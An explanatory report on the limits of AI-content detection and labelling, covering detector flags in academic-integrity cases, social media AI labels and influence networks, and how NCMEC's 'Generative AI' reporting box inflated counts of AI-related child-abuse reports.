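In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 642 abstracts of published papers to improve the prose. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero had flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After the rewriting, Pangram flagged 64% of these and GPTZero 38%, compared with 80% and 49% of recent abstracts. When the model wrote a new abstract from the article, Pangram flagged about 97% and GPTZero about 85%. The flags correctly identified a machine's wording in both cases, but neither a detector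 score nor a Claude watermark can show how much of the thinking was the author's.

Suppose 10,000 students each hand in an essay. AI drafted 1,000 of the essays, polished 3,000 that the students had written themselves, and did not affect the wording of the other 6,000. The detector wrongly flags 0.1% of unassisted essays, ten times Pangram's measured rate on web pages. The other detection rates are assumptions loosely based on the results for abstracts.

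| | Essays | Share flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafted the essay | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| AI polished the student's own draft | 3,000 | 40% | 1,200 |
| No AI in the wording | 6,000 | 0.1% | 6 |
| All essays | 10,000 | | 2,106 |

If the course bans all of this AI use, forbidden use is 40%, and 2,100 of the 2,106 flagged students (99.7%) broke the rule. The other six did nothing wrong, so even under this ban an accused student needs a chance to answer. If the course bans drafting but allows polishing, forbidden use falls to 10%, and only 900 of the flagged students (43%) broke the rule, while 1,206 obeyed it.

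The share of flagged students who broke the rule depends far more on the rule than on the detector's accuracy on human text. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector would flag 60 students who had used no AI instead of 6, but that share would fall only to 97% under the total ban and 42% under the partial one.

Flags become less reliable when students use a "humanizer", software that rewrites text to get it past detectors. When Karr and colleagues put their texts through one, the detectors caught about 4% or fewer of the AI rewrites. If all 1,000 students with AI drafts used a humanizer, detectors would catch about 40 of them. In the course that allows polishing, 97% of the flagged students would then be people who had followed the rule.

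### A conference that used a detector

The 2026 NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, allowed AI only for copy-editing or similar peripheral changes. According to NeurIPS (2026), the chairs ran Pangram on passages of about 100 words and rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of submissions, with no ordinary right of appeal. Pangram had flagged at least 90% of the passages in 77 of these papers. Another 79 had at least 80% flagged and met a further condition, such as having an author with another rejected paper. The threshold was 50% for the remaining 22 because their authors had denied using AI or had not declared it.

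Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90%. Their authors could appeal by supplying a version history and an analysis showing that the AI edits added no substance.

The chairs had tested whether Pangram flagged permitted editing. They had a model edit ten passages from papers older than ChatGPT in the permitted ways, and Pangram flagged none. Karr and colleagues' much higher rates may reflect a prompt that asked for freer rewriting, or a different model and settings. But ten passages are too few to resolve the conflict, because a detector that flags a quarter of such edits would still flag none out of ten about 6% of the time.

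The chairs concede that authors who use AI extensively but believe they do so responsibly are "often indistinguishable" from those who break the policy. They put the burden of proof on the authors because they think it wrong to burden the research community with drawing finer distinctions. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for students in England and Wales, takes the opposite position in its *Casework note*: the university must prove the misconduct. The stakes partly justify the difference, since an author can send a rejected paper elsewhere, but a finding of misconduct can affect a student for years.

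### Students accused on a detector's score

One Australian university accused about 6,000 students of misconduct in 2024, most often for using AI. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that many of these students had done nothing wrong. Universities that keep their detectors say they use them with more care. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* says that a high score does not automatically lead to an allegation.

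A New York case shows how weak a detector's score may be as evidence. Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University, wrote a history essay with help from a tutor in the university's support programme. Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%. The professor gave the essay a zero and reported Newby. He denied using AI, though the report says he acknowledged using Grammarly, which can both check grammar and generate text. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which put the chance of AI authorship at 0%. The university's integrity officer found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

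The professor then emailed Newby to say he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and advised him to contest the finding. Newby appealed, and the officer who had issued the finding denied the appeal.

In January 2026, state trial judge Marber (2026) annulled the finding in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. The professor's email had undermined the accusation. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser, ignored the results from the other detectors, and let one person both issue the finding and handle the appeal. Marber did not decide who wrote the essay, because in such cases a New York court considers only whether a private university acted arbitrarily or departed from its own rules. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* overstated the ruling by reporting that the court had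 found Newby did not use AI to cheat.

If two detectors score the same essay at 100% and 0%, at least one is wrong, and *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) warns that accused writers may raise such conflicts. A student can also try several detectors until one gives a favourable answer. Conflicting scores are therefore a reason to look for other evidence.

### Drafts, references and oral examinations

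Notes, drafts and version histories show how a text developed, which a detector cannot do. *AI and academic misconduct*, a set of five case summaries from the ombudsman (the OIA), includes one about a university that gave an autistic student a zero after a detector report and a comparison with the student's other work. The panel had neither properly considered the student's planning notes nor shared all the comparison material. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct. The same software had flagged an earlier essay that the university had accepted as the student's own. If a detector reacts to a writer's usual style, a second flag adds much less evidence than the first.

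Drafts are also imperfect evidence of who wrote a paper. Some people write in one sitting or save over the same file, so they may have no earlier drafts to show. A determined cheat can ask a chatbot for rough notes or slowly retype its essay into a document that records every change.

References that do not exist look like stronger evidence of AI use, because chatbots are known to invent them. Another university relied heavily on false references when it failed a postgraduate whose essay Turnitin had flagged. The student blamed poor record-keeping and produced the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The OIA noted that the university had not explained why it found this unpersuasive, and the university agreed to rehear the case. A rule against false references would remove the need to determine who wrote them. ICML has such a rule for reviews, and both of its policies hold reviewers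 responsible for invented content, whatever tools they used.

An oral examination tests whether students understand what they handed in, but it works badly after a long delay. One international student who failed such an examination told the OIA that the coursework was too long ago to remember well. The examiners had asked about the subject but never about how the student had done the work. The student had used Grammarly, believing the university allowed it for people whose first language was not English, and the university's reply to the appeal did not seriously address this. The OIA upheld that complaint too.

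Examiners can also misreport the answers. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes a case in which a university said an international student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase. The transcript showed only that the student had looked up synonyms on Google. The ombudsman criticised the finding of AI use, but accepted a separate finding that another person had given the student more help than the proofreading rules allowed, something an AI detector would not have revealed.

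Readers who don't use an AI detector still suspect some essays of being AI-written. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied banned generative AI and made applicants sign a statement that they had not used it. In 2025, 56% submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classed as AI-written. The admissions office did not screen for AI, yet in the two previous years each such essay was associated with an estimated 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission, after adjustment for other differences. In an experiment, staff gave lower marks to essays they believed AI had written. GPTZero flagged about 68% of the essays they suspected. An applicant marked down on a mistaken suspicion would never learn of it and so could not respond.

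### Knowledge of the rule and the size of the penalty

An admission can settle the question of AI use more firmly than any detector. One student told examiners that AI had helped write a dissertation, after failing to declare it on a form that asked. The university gave the dissertation a mark of zero, and the OIA found the decision reasonable. The university had also looked at the student's drafts and explanations. Its policy said plainly that failing to acknowledge AI was misconduct, and it had pointed the student to this rule in an earlier misconduct case. The International Conference on Learning Representations has a similar rule for 2026, which lets authors use language models but requires them to disclose that use. Compliance with such rules depends on whether the person disclosed using AI.

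The OIA also asks universities to consider whether a disability or an unfamiliar language affected a student's understanding of what the rules allowed, and to explain why a lighter penalty would not be enough. For minor or first offences, it considers teaching better than punishment.

ICML's penalties were uneven. One flagged review was enough for a reciprocal reviewer to lose a paper, while the 108 flagged reviewers who were not reciprocal reviewers of an active submission lost no paper under this rule. The 497 rejections also penalized co-authors, whether or not they knew how their colleague had written a review. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that a reviewer who breaks the policy may forfeit every submission on which they are an author. The penalty should therefore not have surprised co-authors, but they may have had no way to prevent the violation.

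## AI labels and deceptive networks on social media

In May 2024, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began labelling posts "Made with AI". Photographers soon found the label on ordinary photographs. Peter Yan had used an AI tool to remove a rubbish bin from his photograph of Mount Fuji, and Instagram gave it the same label as a fully AI-generated image.

PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) describes a test in which the photography site's staff removed one tiny speck from a picture of the Galata Tower in Istanbul. When they used Generative Fill, an AI feature of Photoshop, Instagram labelled the upload "Made with AI". When they used three of Photoshop's other retouching tools, the results looked the same but no label appeared. The label also didn't appear when they pasted the AI-edited picture into a new file and saved it again. Instagram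 was evidently reacting to a trace that one tool had left in the file. That trace was easy to remove and gave viewers almost no information about the picture.

Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" in July 2024. According to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, which summarises Meta's own case study, the company had found that it was applying the old label even to minor AI edits, and wanted one that covered content made or edited with AI tools. The new label is accurate more often because it is less specific. Someone who sees "AI info" on a photograph of a bombed street cannot tell whether AI generated the street or removed a speck of dust from the sky. Meta does not label advertisements when its own AI tools have only resized an image or corrected its colours.

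### What platforms label now

EU law now requires providers of AI systems to mark their output, but social media companies decide what to do with the marks. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the measures that the largest platforms can take against risks to elections, public security and public debate. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac et al., 2026) audited how Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube use such labels.

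For one part of the audit, on 21 September 2026, the researchers used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, and posted them from an empty account. Fifteen of the 17 files carried provenance signals that free tools could detect. A day later the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 82%, up from 14% of AI uploads in an earlier test that the researchers cite. The two tests used different tools and files, but such a large rise suggests real improvement.

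At the end of August, the researchers also collected 10,722 recent posts, mostly by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and recorded which ones had an AI label.

| Platform | Test uploads labelled | Posts found with risk-related keywords that had an AI label | What creators must label themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 19% | Realistic video and audio, but not images |
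| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 11% | Realistic-looking scenes or people |
| X | 7 of 17 | 1% | No explicit requirement |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 5% | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered |

The percentages in the middle column cannot be used to rank the platforms, because nobody knows how much AI content each one carries. To estimate how much the labels miss, the researchers examined 500 of the posts by hand. The 400 they had found with risk-related keywords included 43 deepfakes, and 14 of these (33%) had a platform label. With so few deepfakes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 47% from sampling error alone. The sample probably also lacks the most convincing fakes, since the researchers counted a post as synthetic only when they saw clear signs of it. Five posts in which they found no such signs had an AI label.

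Even complete labelling would not settle whether content is deceptive. Rijsbosch and colleagues defined deepfakes using the European Commission's guidelines, under which the creator's intention does not matter. A film student's realistic street scene can qualify as a deepfake if viewers would take it for a real recording. The researchers also saw plenty of material that fell outside the definition but could still do harm, such as clearly stylised depictions of politicians.

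Labelling seems to be a small part of what platforms do about synthetic media. Platforms must report their moderation decisions to a public EU database, and Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, examined the 153 million reports tagged "synthetic media" between September 2023 and April 2026. Platforms reported removing the content in about 130 million cases, reducing its reach in 19 million, and labelling it in 1.4 million, less than 1%. Sekwenz cautions that the tag does not show why a platform acted. A fake nude, for instance, may have broken a rule on sexual content that applies equally to real photographs. Platforms may also apply many labels that they never report to the database.

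### Process labels and harm labels

A process label, such as "AI-generated", describes how content was made, while a harm label warns that content may mislead, whatever tools were used. Meta has both kinds. Its "AI info" label is a process label. Its "High Risk" label is for digitally created or altered media that could seriously deceive the public on an important matter, and "High Risk AI" adds a statement about AI to that warning.

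In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of label in experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading, such as a picture of Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest. The post had either no label or one of several. Participants said how likely they were to share it, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed its claim.

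In the first experiment, with 3,223 people in October 2023, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical viewer from the middle of the group to about the 44th percentile. A "Manipulated" label lowered belief by 0.27 and a "False" label by 0.23, although the difference between "False" and "AI-generated" could be due to chance. The "AI-generated" label barely changed people's stated willingness to share the post, while the labels that did not mention AI all reduced it.

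The second experiment, with 4,356 people that December, varied the labels' wording more systematically. Some labels said only that AI had generated the image, some only that it could mislead people, and some said both. The combined label reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations, one of the largest effects. The label that mentioned only AI again had no significant effect on sharing.

That result might be enough for a platform that only wants to inform viewers, but slowing down a false story takes more than a statement about AI. The participants also reported what they would do, outside a real feed. Every post they saw was synthetic and misleading, so the experiments could not show how an AI label affects an accurate post.

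For *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan used a more realistic mixture of six AI-made or AI-altered images and six real news photographs. In April 2025 they showed these to 877 German Instagram users and asked whether each event had happened. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images had labels. The "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the labelled images by 0.27 standard deviations and the "Misleading" label by 0.28, so the two worked about equally well here. However, the text under "Misleading" also said that the post contained AI-generated media, so the study doesn't cleanly separate the effects of the two labels.

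### True claims with labelled images

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment for separating AI origin from falsehood. The researchers showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Twelve posts made true claims and twelve made false ones, and in each set, six images were AI-generated and six were human-made. One group saw no labels. A second group saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image. For a third group, the label was missing from some AI images and appeared on some human-made ones.

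If labels had made people think harder about what was true, their judgements should have improved across the board. Instead, people seemed to take the label as a sign that the claim was false and its absence as a sign that it was true:

- They were better at rejecting false claims shown with AI images. They rejected 84.9% of them when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not.
- They were less likely to believe true claims shown with AI images.
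- They were more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made images, which mostly had no label.
- Their belief in true claims shown with human-made images did not change.

The gain and the losses roughly cancelled out. The researchers' overall measure of how well people told true claims from false ones fell from 0.47 to 0.41. For someone with no leaning towards either answer, that means judging about 58% of posts correctly instead of 59%. These effects are small, and the researchers had to write most of the true captions for AI images themselves because they found too few real examples. Even so, the result suggests that accurate labels don't necessarily lead to more accurate beliefs.

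Pawelczyk and colleagues found a similar side effect. People who had seen labels on some images believed the unlabelled ones slightly more, by about a fifth of the amount that a label reduced belief. The increase was clearer for real photographs than for unlabelled AI images. That difference would make the effect fairly harmless, but the study was too small to confirm the difference. Altay and Gilardi, whose earlier work Höltervennhoff and colleagues discuss, found no such effect for news headlines. If it does occur with images, labelling a third of deepfakes could make the rest slightly more believable.

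Labels also seem to affect people's opinions of a text more than their opinions of its subject. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, gave a representative sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income. A note that ChatGPT had generated the article lowered its accuracy rating by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and made readers less interested in the policy, but did not significantly change their support for it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reached the same conclusion about persuasive messages on policy.

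More detailed labels may help with the problem that Peter Yan had. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes a trial system in which creators mark the parts of an image that AI changed and explain why they made the changes. Fifteen creators and 15 viewers tried it with posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Creators liked being able to explain themselves, and viewers became more alert to partial edits. But viewers who approved of a creator's explanation did not always trust what the picture showed. That seems sensible, because a person can give a full and honest account of how they made an image and still be wrong about the event.

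### What a caption can do

A picture on its own often makes no claim that could be true or false. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (Guan, Arosemena and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI-generated protest scene. The image is an illustration when it is described accurately, but if a caption presents the same file as a particular demonstration in a particular city, it becomes false evidence that the demonstration took place.

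Real footage can also deceive. In March 2025 the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte was sent to the International Criminal Court in the Netherlands. A few days later, a Facebook user reshared a video of a large crowd with the text "Netherland" across it and the caption "Netherlands supporters". Meta said the footage appeared to come from an anti-corruption protest in Serbia. Someone had added pro-Duterte chants to the soundtrack.

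The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, let the post stay on Facebook. But in *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*, it found that Meta should have given the video a "High-Risk" label because the video could deceive people on a matter of public importance. The video qualified for that label only because of the added sound and text, since Meta's rule requires signs that the media was digitally created or altered. An untouched photograph of the Serbian crowd, captioned with the same lie, would not qualify and would have to wait for a fact-checker. Tech Policy Press makes the same point by contrasting a photograph cropped to mislead with an AI-made infographic whose figures are correct.

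As First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* explains, Twitter, now X, once had a policy of assessing separately whether someone had fabricated or manipulated the media, whether the person sharing it did so deceptively, and whether it was likely to cause harm. A moderator could answer the first question from the file but needed to consider the caption, the account and the audience to answer the others.

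### A fake video and the accounts behind it

On 15 June 2025, two days into a war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that called itself a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings with the text "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". The person who posted it was in the Philippines. The page had 161,000 followers, and the post received more than 700,000 views.

According to the Oversight Board's 2026 decision on the Haifa video, six users reported the post nine times, but Meta's automated systems never passed it to a human reviewer. A classifier sent it to outside fact-checkers, who had more material than they could handle and never rated it. Several commenters pointed out that the video was AI-generated. At the time, Meta could add the "AI info" label automatically only to still images, and the person who posted the video had not declared that it was AI-generated. When the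 Board took up the case, Meta replied that the post broke no rule that called for removal and needed no label.

The Board disagreed about the label, but it had more effect by asking Meta who was running the page, after noticing "obvious signals of deception". Meta investigated and disabled the accounts of three administrators. One had misrepresented their identity. Another's account belonged to the same person or organisation as an account Meta had already disabled. The third had used deceptive methods to inflate engagement, which Meta's spam policy forbids. Disabling the accounts also removed the page and its video. Until then, the page had been eligible to earn money through Stars, a scheme in which viewers pay creators.

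Meta disabled the accounts on three grounds, none of which was about AI. It would have had the same reasons to act if the same people had posted old footage from another war. The Board concluded that Meta could have prevented the harm by properly enforcing its rules on behaviour, and would then not have needed to rely on labels, which often fail. It also warned that a post is not a legitimate target for restriction merely because it is AI-made and misleading.

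### Actors, behaviour and content

The Board's approach resembles one that platforms' trust-and-safety teams, which handle abuse, have used for years. Camille François, then at the network-analysis company Graphika, set it out in 2019. *Actors, Behaviors, Content: A Disinformation ABC* divides the problem into three parts. Manipulative actors knowingly run deceptive campaigns and hide who they are or what they want. Deceptive behaviour is the use of techniques such as fake accounts and purchased engagement to make a few people look like many. Harmful content is the material itself.

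In the Haifa case, the administrator with the false identity comes under actors, the inflated engagement under behaviour and the video under content. AI can be involved in any of these, by supplying a face for an invented person, writing comments for a hundred accounts or generating the video.

Meta's rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour covers "coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal" in which fake accounts are central to the operation. Meta says it looks at how the people behind a network act, regardless of what they post or which country they are in. A network of fake citizens can therefore break the rule while posting only true statements, whereas a person who spreads a falsehood under their own name does not break it, though other rules may apply. Meta did not invoke this rule against the Haifa page, where the violations it listed concerned individual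 accounts.

The rule covers evidence of intent that no single post contains. Sincere supporters of a government could write one comment praising it, or ten similar ones. But if one office runs all ten accounts under invented names, it is trying to make readers believe that ten people agree, which an honest supporter would have little reason to do.

### A network that Meta removed in 2025

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* for the first quarter of 2025 describes a network from China that targeted people in Myanmar, Taiwan and Japan. Meta removed 157 Facebook accounts, 19 pages, one group and 17 Instagram accounts. Many real people hold each of the opinions the network posted. In Myanmar it supported the military junta and criticised the resistance, in Taiwan it accused politicians and military leaders of corruption, and in Japan it criticised the government's military ties with the United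 States.

What made the network a violation was the way its operators worked:

- They ran fake accounts in three separate clusters, which posted about current events in the target countries in English, Burmese, Mandarin and Japanese.
- They appeared to use an account farm, an operation that turns out new fake accounts in bulk.
- In Taiwan, they ran pages that claimed to publish anonymous submissions from the public, which made the operators' own material look like local opinion.

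AI reportedly played a small part. The operators had probably used it to make profile photos for some of the accounts. A generated face can help an investigator because it belongs to no real person, and similar faces across dozens of accounts that also coordinate their posts would be suspicious. But a generated face alone is weak evidence, because many honest users have AI-made profile pictures and the operators could have stolen photographs of real people instead.

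The same report covers a larger network in Romania, with 658 Facebook accounts, 14 pages and two Instagram accounts. Its operators posed as Romanians, posted about sport, travel and local news, and commented on posts by politicians and news outlets. They created matching profiles for these fake personas on YouTube, X and TikTok, and used proxy servers to hide their location. Most of their comments drew no response from real users, so the intent to deceive is much better documented than any harm.

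AI text generation could make repeated wording, one of the older clues to a deceptive network, less useful. Operators who once pasted the same sentence into a hundred accounts can now have a model write a hundred versions. They still need the accounts, which share creation dates, network connections, posting times and sometimes advertising bills. AI companies look for similar patterns among their own users' accounts.

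### When genuine activists look like a network

Activists also coordinate by agreeing on slogans, posting at the same hour and asking their followers to flood a politician's page with comments. Some use false names for good reason. In 2020 the legal scholar Evelyn Douek asked in Slate what "coordinated inauthentic behavior" means. Her example was the teenagers and K-pop fans who reserved tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa with no plan to attend. They worked together to mislead the campaign about its support, but many people saw this as a prank or a protest.

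Facebook had already disrupted real activists' work in an investigation of this kind. In July 2018 it removed a group of fake accounts and pages, including a page called "Resisters", which had created an event for a protest against a white nationalist rally in Washington. The fake administrators had persuaded the managers of five genuine pages to co-host the event, and hundreds of people had said they would attend. Facebook deleted the event along with the network. Local organisers objected that the protest was real and that it was theirs.

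Defenders of the rule can reply that it applies only when fake accounts are central to the operation. It doesn't cover people who campaign together under their own identities, however closely they coordinate, or the Tulsa pranksters if they used their ordinary accounts. In the Washington case, Facebook's finding about the "Resisters" page could be right even though the protest was genuine. Its mistake was removing the event, when it could have removed the fake administrators and left the event to the real ones.

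This reply is persuasive for activists who organise openly, but less so for a dissident who keeps several accounts under invented names because the police read Facebook. That person's conduct may look much like a small influence operation, and a platform may not have the facts that distinguish the two, such as who is paying and what would happen to the person if their name came out. Meta's public reports describe the conduct it found but give little of the technical evidence that linked the accounts, so outsiders can seldom check a borderline decision. People who lose their accounts therefore need to see the accusation and have a way to answer it.

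Meta's rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour also misses some organised campaigns because it applies only when fake accounts are involved. In May 2026 the European fact-checking network EFCSN (2026) sent the Oversight Board a comment on an AI-generated video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar that appeared during that year's election campaign. The network asked Meta to add an informative label whenever content carries a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public, and raised the role of creators with ties to political parties. If such creators post under their own names, the rule does not cover them, even if a party tells them what to say. Showing that a party had directed them would take evidence such as payments or instructions, which an AI label on the video would not provide.

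## The "Generative AI" box on child-protection reports

Technology companies also mark AI involvement in reports that the public never sees. US law requires them to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that they become aware of on their services, along with attempts to entice or traffic children. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run since 1998 by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit. NCMEC's analysts label the files, try to work out where the offence took place and make the reports available to police. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the line received 21.3 million reports that year, more than 99% from companies.

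NCMEC calls a report a referral if police can act on it, which usually means it contains details of the user, the imagery and a possible location. It classes a report as informational if the company supplied too little information, or if many people have already reported the image.

Since October 2023, companies have been able to mark a reported file as AI-generated by ticking a "Generative AI" box. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* quotes the official definition, which is that the file "contains content that is believed to be Generative Artificial Intelligence". Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, knew from interviewing companies and NCMEC for an earlier study that companies also ticked the box for other reasons.

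### What the 2025 total contained

NCMEC counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The count covers more than reports with the "Generative AI" box ticked. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), it also includes images and videos that NCMEC's own staff labelled as AI-generated, and chats and other activity in which AI played some part.

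About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon AI Services, an account Amazon used to report suspected CSAM in data it was collecting to train AI models. NCMEC found nothing in them that police could act on. Amazon later withdrew nearly all of them, and NCMEC cut its total to "more than 400,000". The table compares NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page before and after the correction.

| What the reports concerned | First count | Revised count |
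|---|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million | No separate entry |
| CSAM that companies said they had found in training data | 12,000+ | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | 7,000+ | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ | 30,000+ |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000+ | 145,000+ |
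| Other uses of AI, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000+ | 3,000+ |
| AI involved in some unknown way | 133,000+ | 200,000+ |
| Total | 1.5 million | 400,000+ |

Reports of users who had actually generated or possessed AI-made material make up about 2% of the revised total. NCMEC's annual report gives a much larger figure, 182,000, for offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" it, which matches the sum of three of these groups. The 145,000 reports without a text prompt make up four-fifths of that figure. In those cases somebody gave an AI tool an existing file, but without the prompt an analyst may be unable to tell what the person wanted the tool to do with it.

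For about half of the revised total, NCMEC knows only that AI was somehow involved. That group grew by 67,000 between the two versions, and NCMEC does not explain why. It may have been correcting its arithmetic, since the groups it first published added up to about 70,000 less than 1.5 million.

The 2024 figure of 67,000 is not a reliable baseline either. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports that year, which is almost half of the total if NCMEC counted all of them as AI-related.

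### How the mid-year figure became a flood of AI images

In July 2025 the *New York Times* published NCMEC's figures for the first half of the year, which showed 485,000 AI-related reports, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The headline said that AI-generated images of abuse were flooding the internet. Pfefferkorn describes how other news reports repeated this for six months and a Senate bill's press release cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate. NCMEC worded its own blog post that autumn more carefully but did not break the number down.

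In January 2026 Bloomberg published Amazon's explanation in an article that The Star also ran as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026). A spokesperson said none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. An automatic tool had compared the training data with a database of hashes, or file fingerprints, of known material showing real victims. Pfefferkorn calculated from this that at least 78% of the mid-year reports involved no AI-generated CSAM.

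Most of Amazon's reports turned out to involve no CSAM of any kind. In April, Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that its staff had reviewed all 1,098,047 matches from 2025. They confirmed 4,376, about one in 250, and Amazon retracted the rest. Within nine months, the public explanation of these reports changed from AI-made images to known images of real children, then to false alarms.

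This is the base-rate problem on a very large scale. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If that means at least two billion, the tool wrongly flagged at most about one item in 1,800, yet 99.6% of its flags were wrong.

The surge in the headlines was mostly false, but there was a smaller real increase. Pfefferkorn concluded in January that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume", partly because Fallon McNulty, the head of the CyberTipline, had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". NCMEC's breakdown, published two months later, does not support this. Even without Amazon, the revised total is about six times the figure for 2024, and NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, counted 3,443 AI-generated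 videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, though AI material was still a relatively small share of its reports (IWF, 2026).

### Amazon's explanation and NCMEC's

In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says that when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, it told NCMEC the reports would not be actionable because the data came from third parties. The company says it used a separate channel so that these reports would not dilute its others, and deliberately set a low matching threshold to avoid missing anything.

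A low threshold makes sense for cleaning training data, because a developer loses almost nothing by deleting a harmless picture. It makes less sense for deciding what to report, because every false alarm goes to an organisation that is looking for children in danger. Amazon used the same matches for both purposes and did not have people check them first.

NCMEC says the reports did not even include the file or its hash, and that it plainly told Amazon it could do nothing with them. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it learned of the false positives only in January 2026. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, NCMEC also said an Amazon representative had described the company's systems as deliberately designed not to keep information about the content or the user. Amazon said in January that it did not have the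 data for an actionable report. By April it had found web addresses for at least some of the confirmed material, so some of the missing information could be recovered.

Pfefferkorn blames both organisations. Amazon could have explained its reports in a few sentences at the start, and NCMEC designed the form and released a total that readers were likely to misunderstand.

### What one mark can cover

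Pfefferkorn's examples and NCMEC's own categories show how many different situations can produce an "AI-related" report. Each requires different work from an investigator.

| Situation | What an investigator would need to find out |
|---|---|
| A scan finds a known image in training data | Which website it came from, whether it is still there and who posted it; the AI company may have no user to investigate |
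| A user generates an image | Whose account it was, what they asked for and whether they started from a picture of a real child |
| A user asks for such an image and the tool refuses | The exact request and whether the user kept trying; there may be no image |
| A user uploads an existing image to an AI tool | Where they got it, what they wanted done with it and whether police already know the child |
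| A user shares an AI-made image on social media | Whether they made it, who received it and whether it depicts a real child, such as a classmate |
| A company flags a conversation with a chatbot | Whether the user is a child, whether the chat refers to a real one and whether anyone is in immediate danger |

An investigator needs the source of the material, the account behind it, what the person did, and any sign that a real child is identifiable. The reporting form has room for all of this. Boostport's *cybertipline* (2026), software that a third party generated from NCMEC's technical specification, has optional fields for a file's web address, the user's account and location, and the victim. Its only AI field is a yes-or-no mark on an individual file. The tags for a whole report cover matters such as sextortion and spam, but not AI. A company reporting a written request with no file attached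 would have to explain the AI connection in free text.

It is unclear how Amazon's reports entered the AI total. Pfefferkorn assumes that Amazon ticked the "Generative AI" box every time. But NCMEC says that companies marked only about 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated from 2023 to 2025, and that Amazon's reports came without files. NCMEC may have counted the reports because of the account's name.

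The figure of 11,000 also shows how often companies leave the box empty. NCMEC's staff applied the AI label to about 14 times as many files. Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025) attributes this to incentives. Companies must report CSAM whether or not AI made it, but the law leaves most of the form optional, so a moderator with a long queue gains nothing by investigating a file's origin. The STOP CSAM Act, a bill in Congress, would change that. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* summarises a study Pfefferkorn worked on, which drew on 52 interviews and found that mainstream platforms leave the task of determining a file's origin to NCMEC and the police. An empty box is therefore poor evidence that an image is a photograph.

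### What has changed since

The form does not seem to have changed much. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn in January that it was early in a multi-year effort to modernise its reporting systems, partly to allow "more granular and clearer reporting". It added that better forms would not help if companies chose to leave them blank. Boostport's March version still had the single AI mark. In June, Ossoff (2026), a US senator from Georgia, asked NCMEC to define a "generative AI nexus" and to provide separate counts for chatbot conversations, AI-generated material and reports that police could act on.

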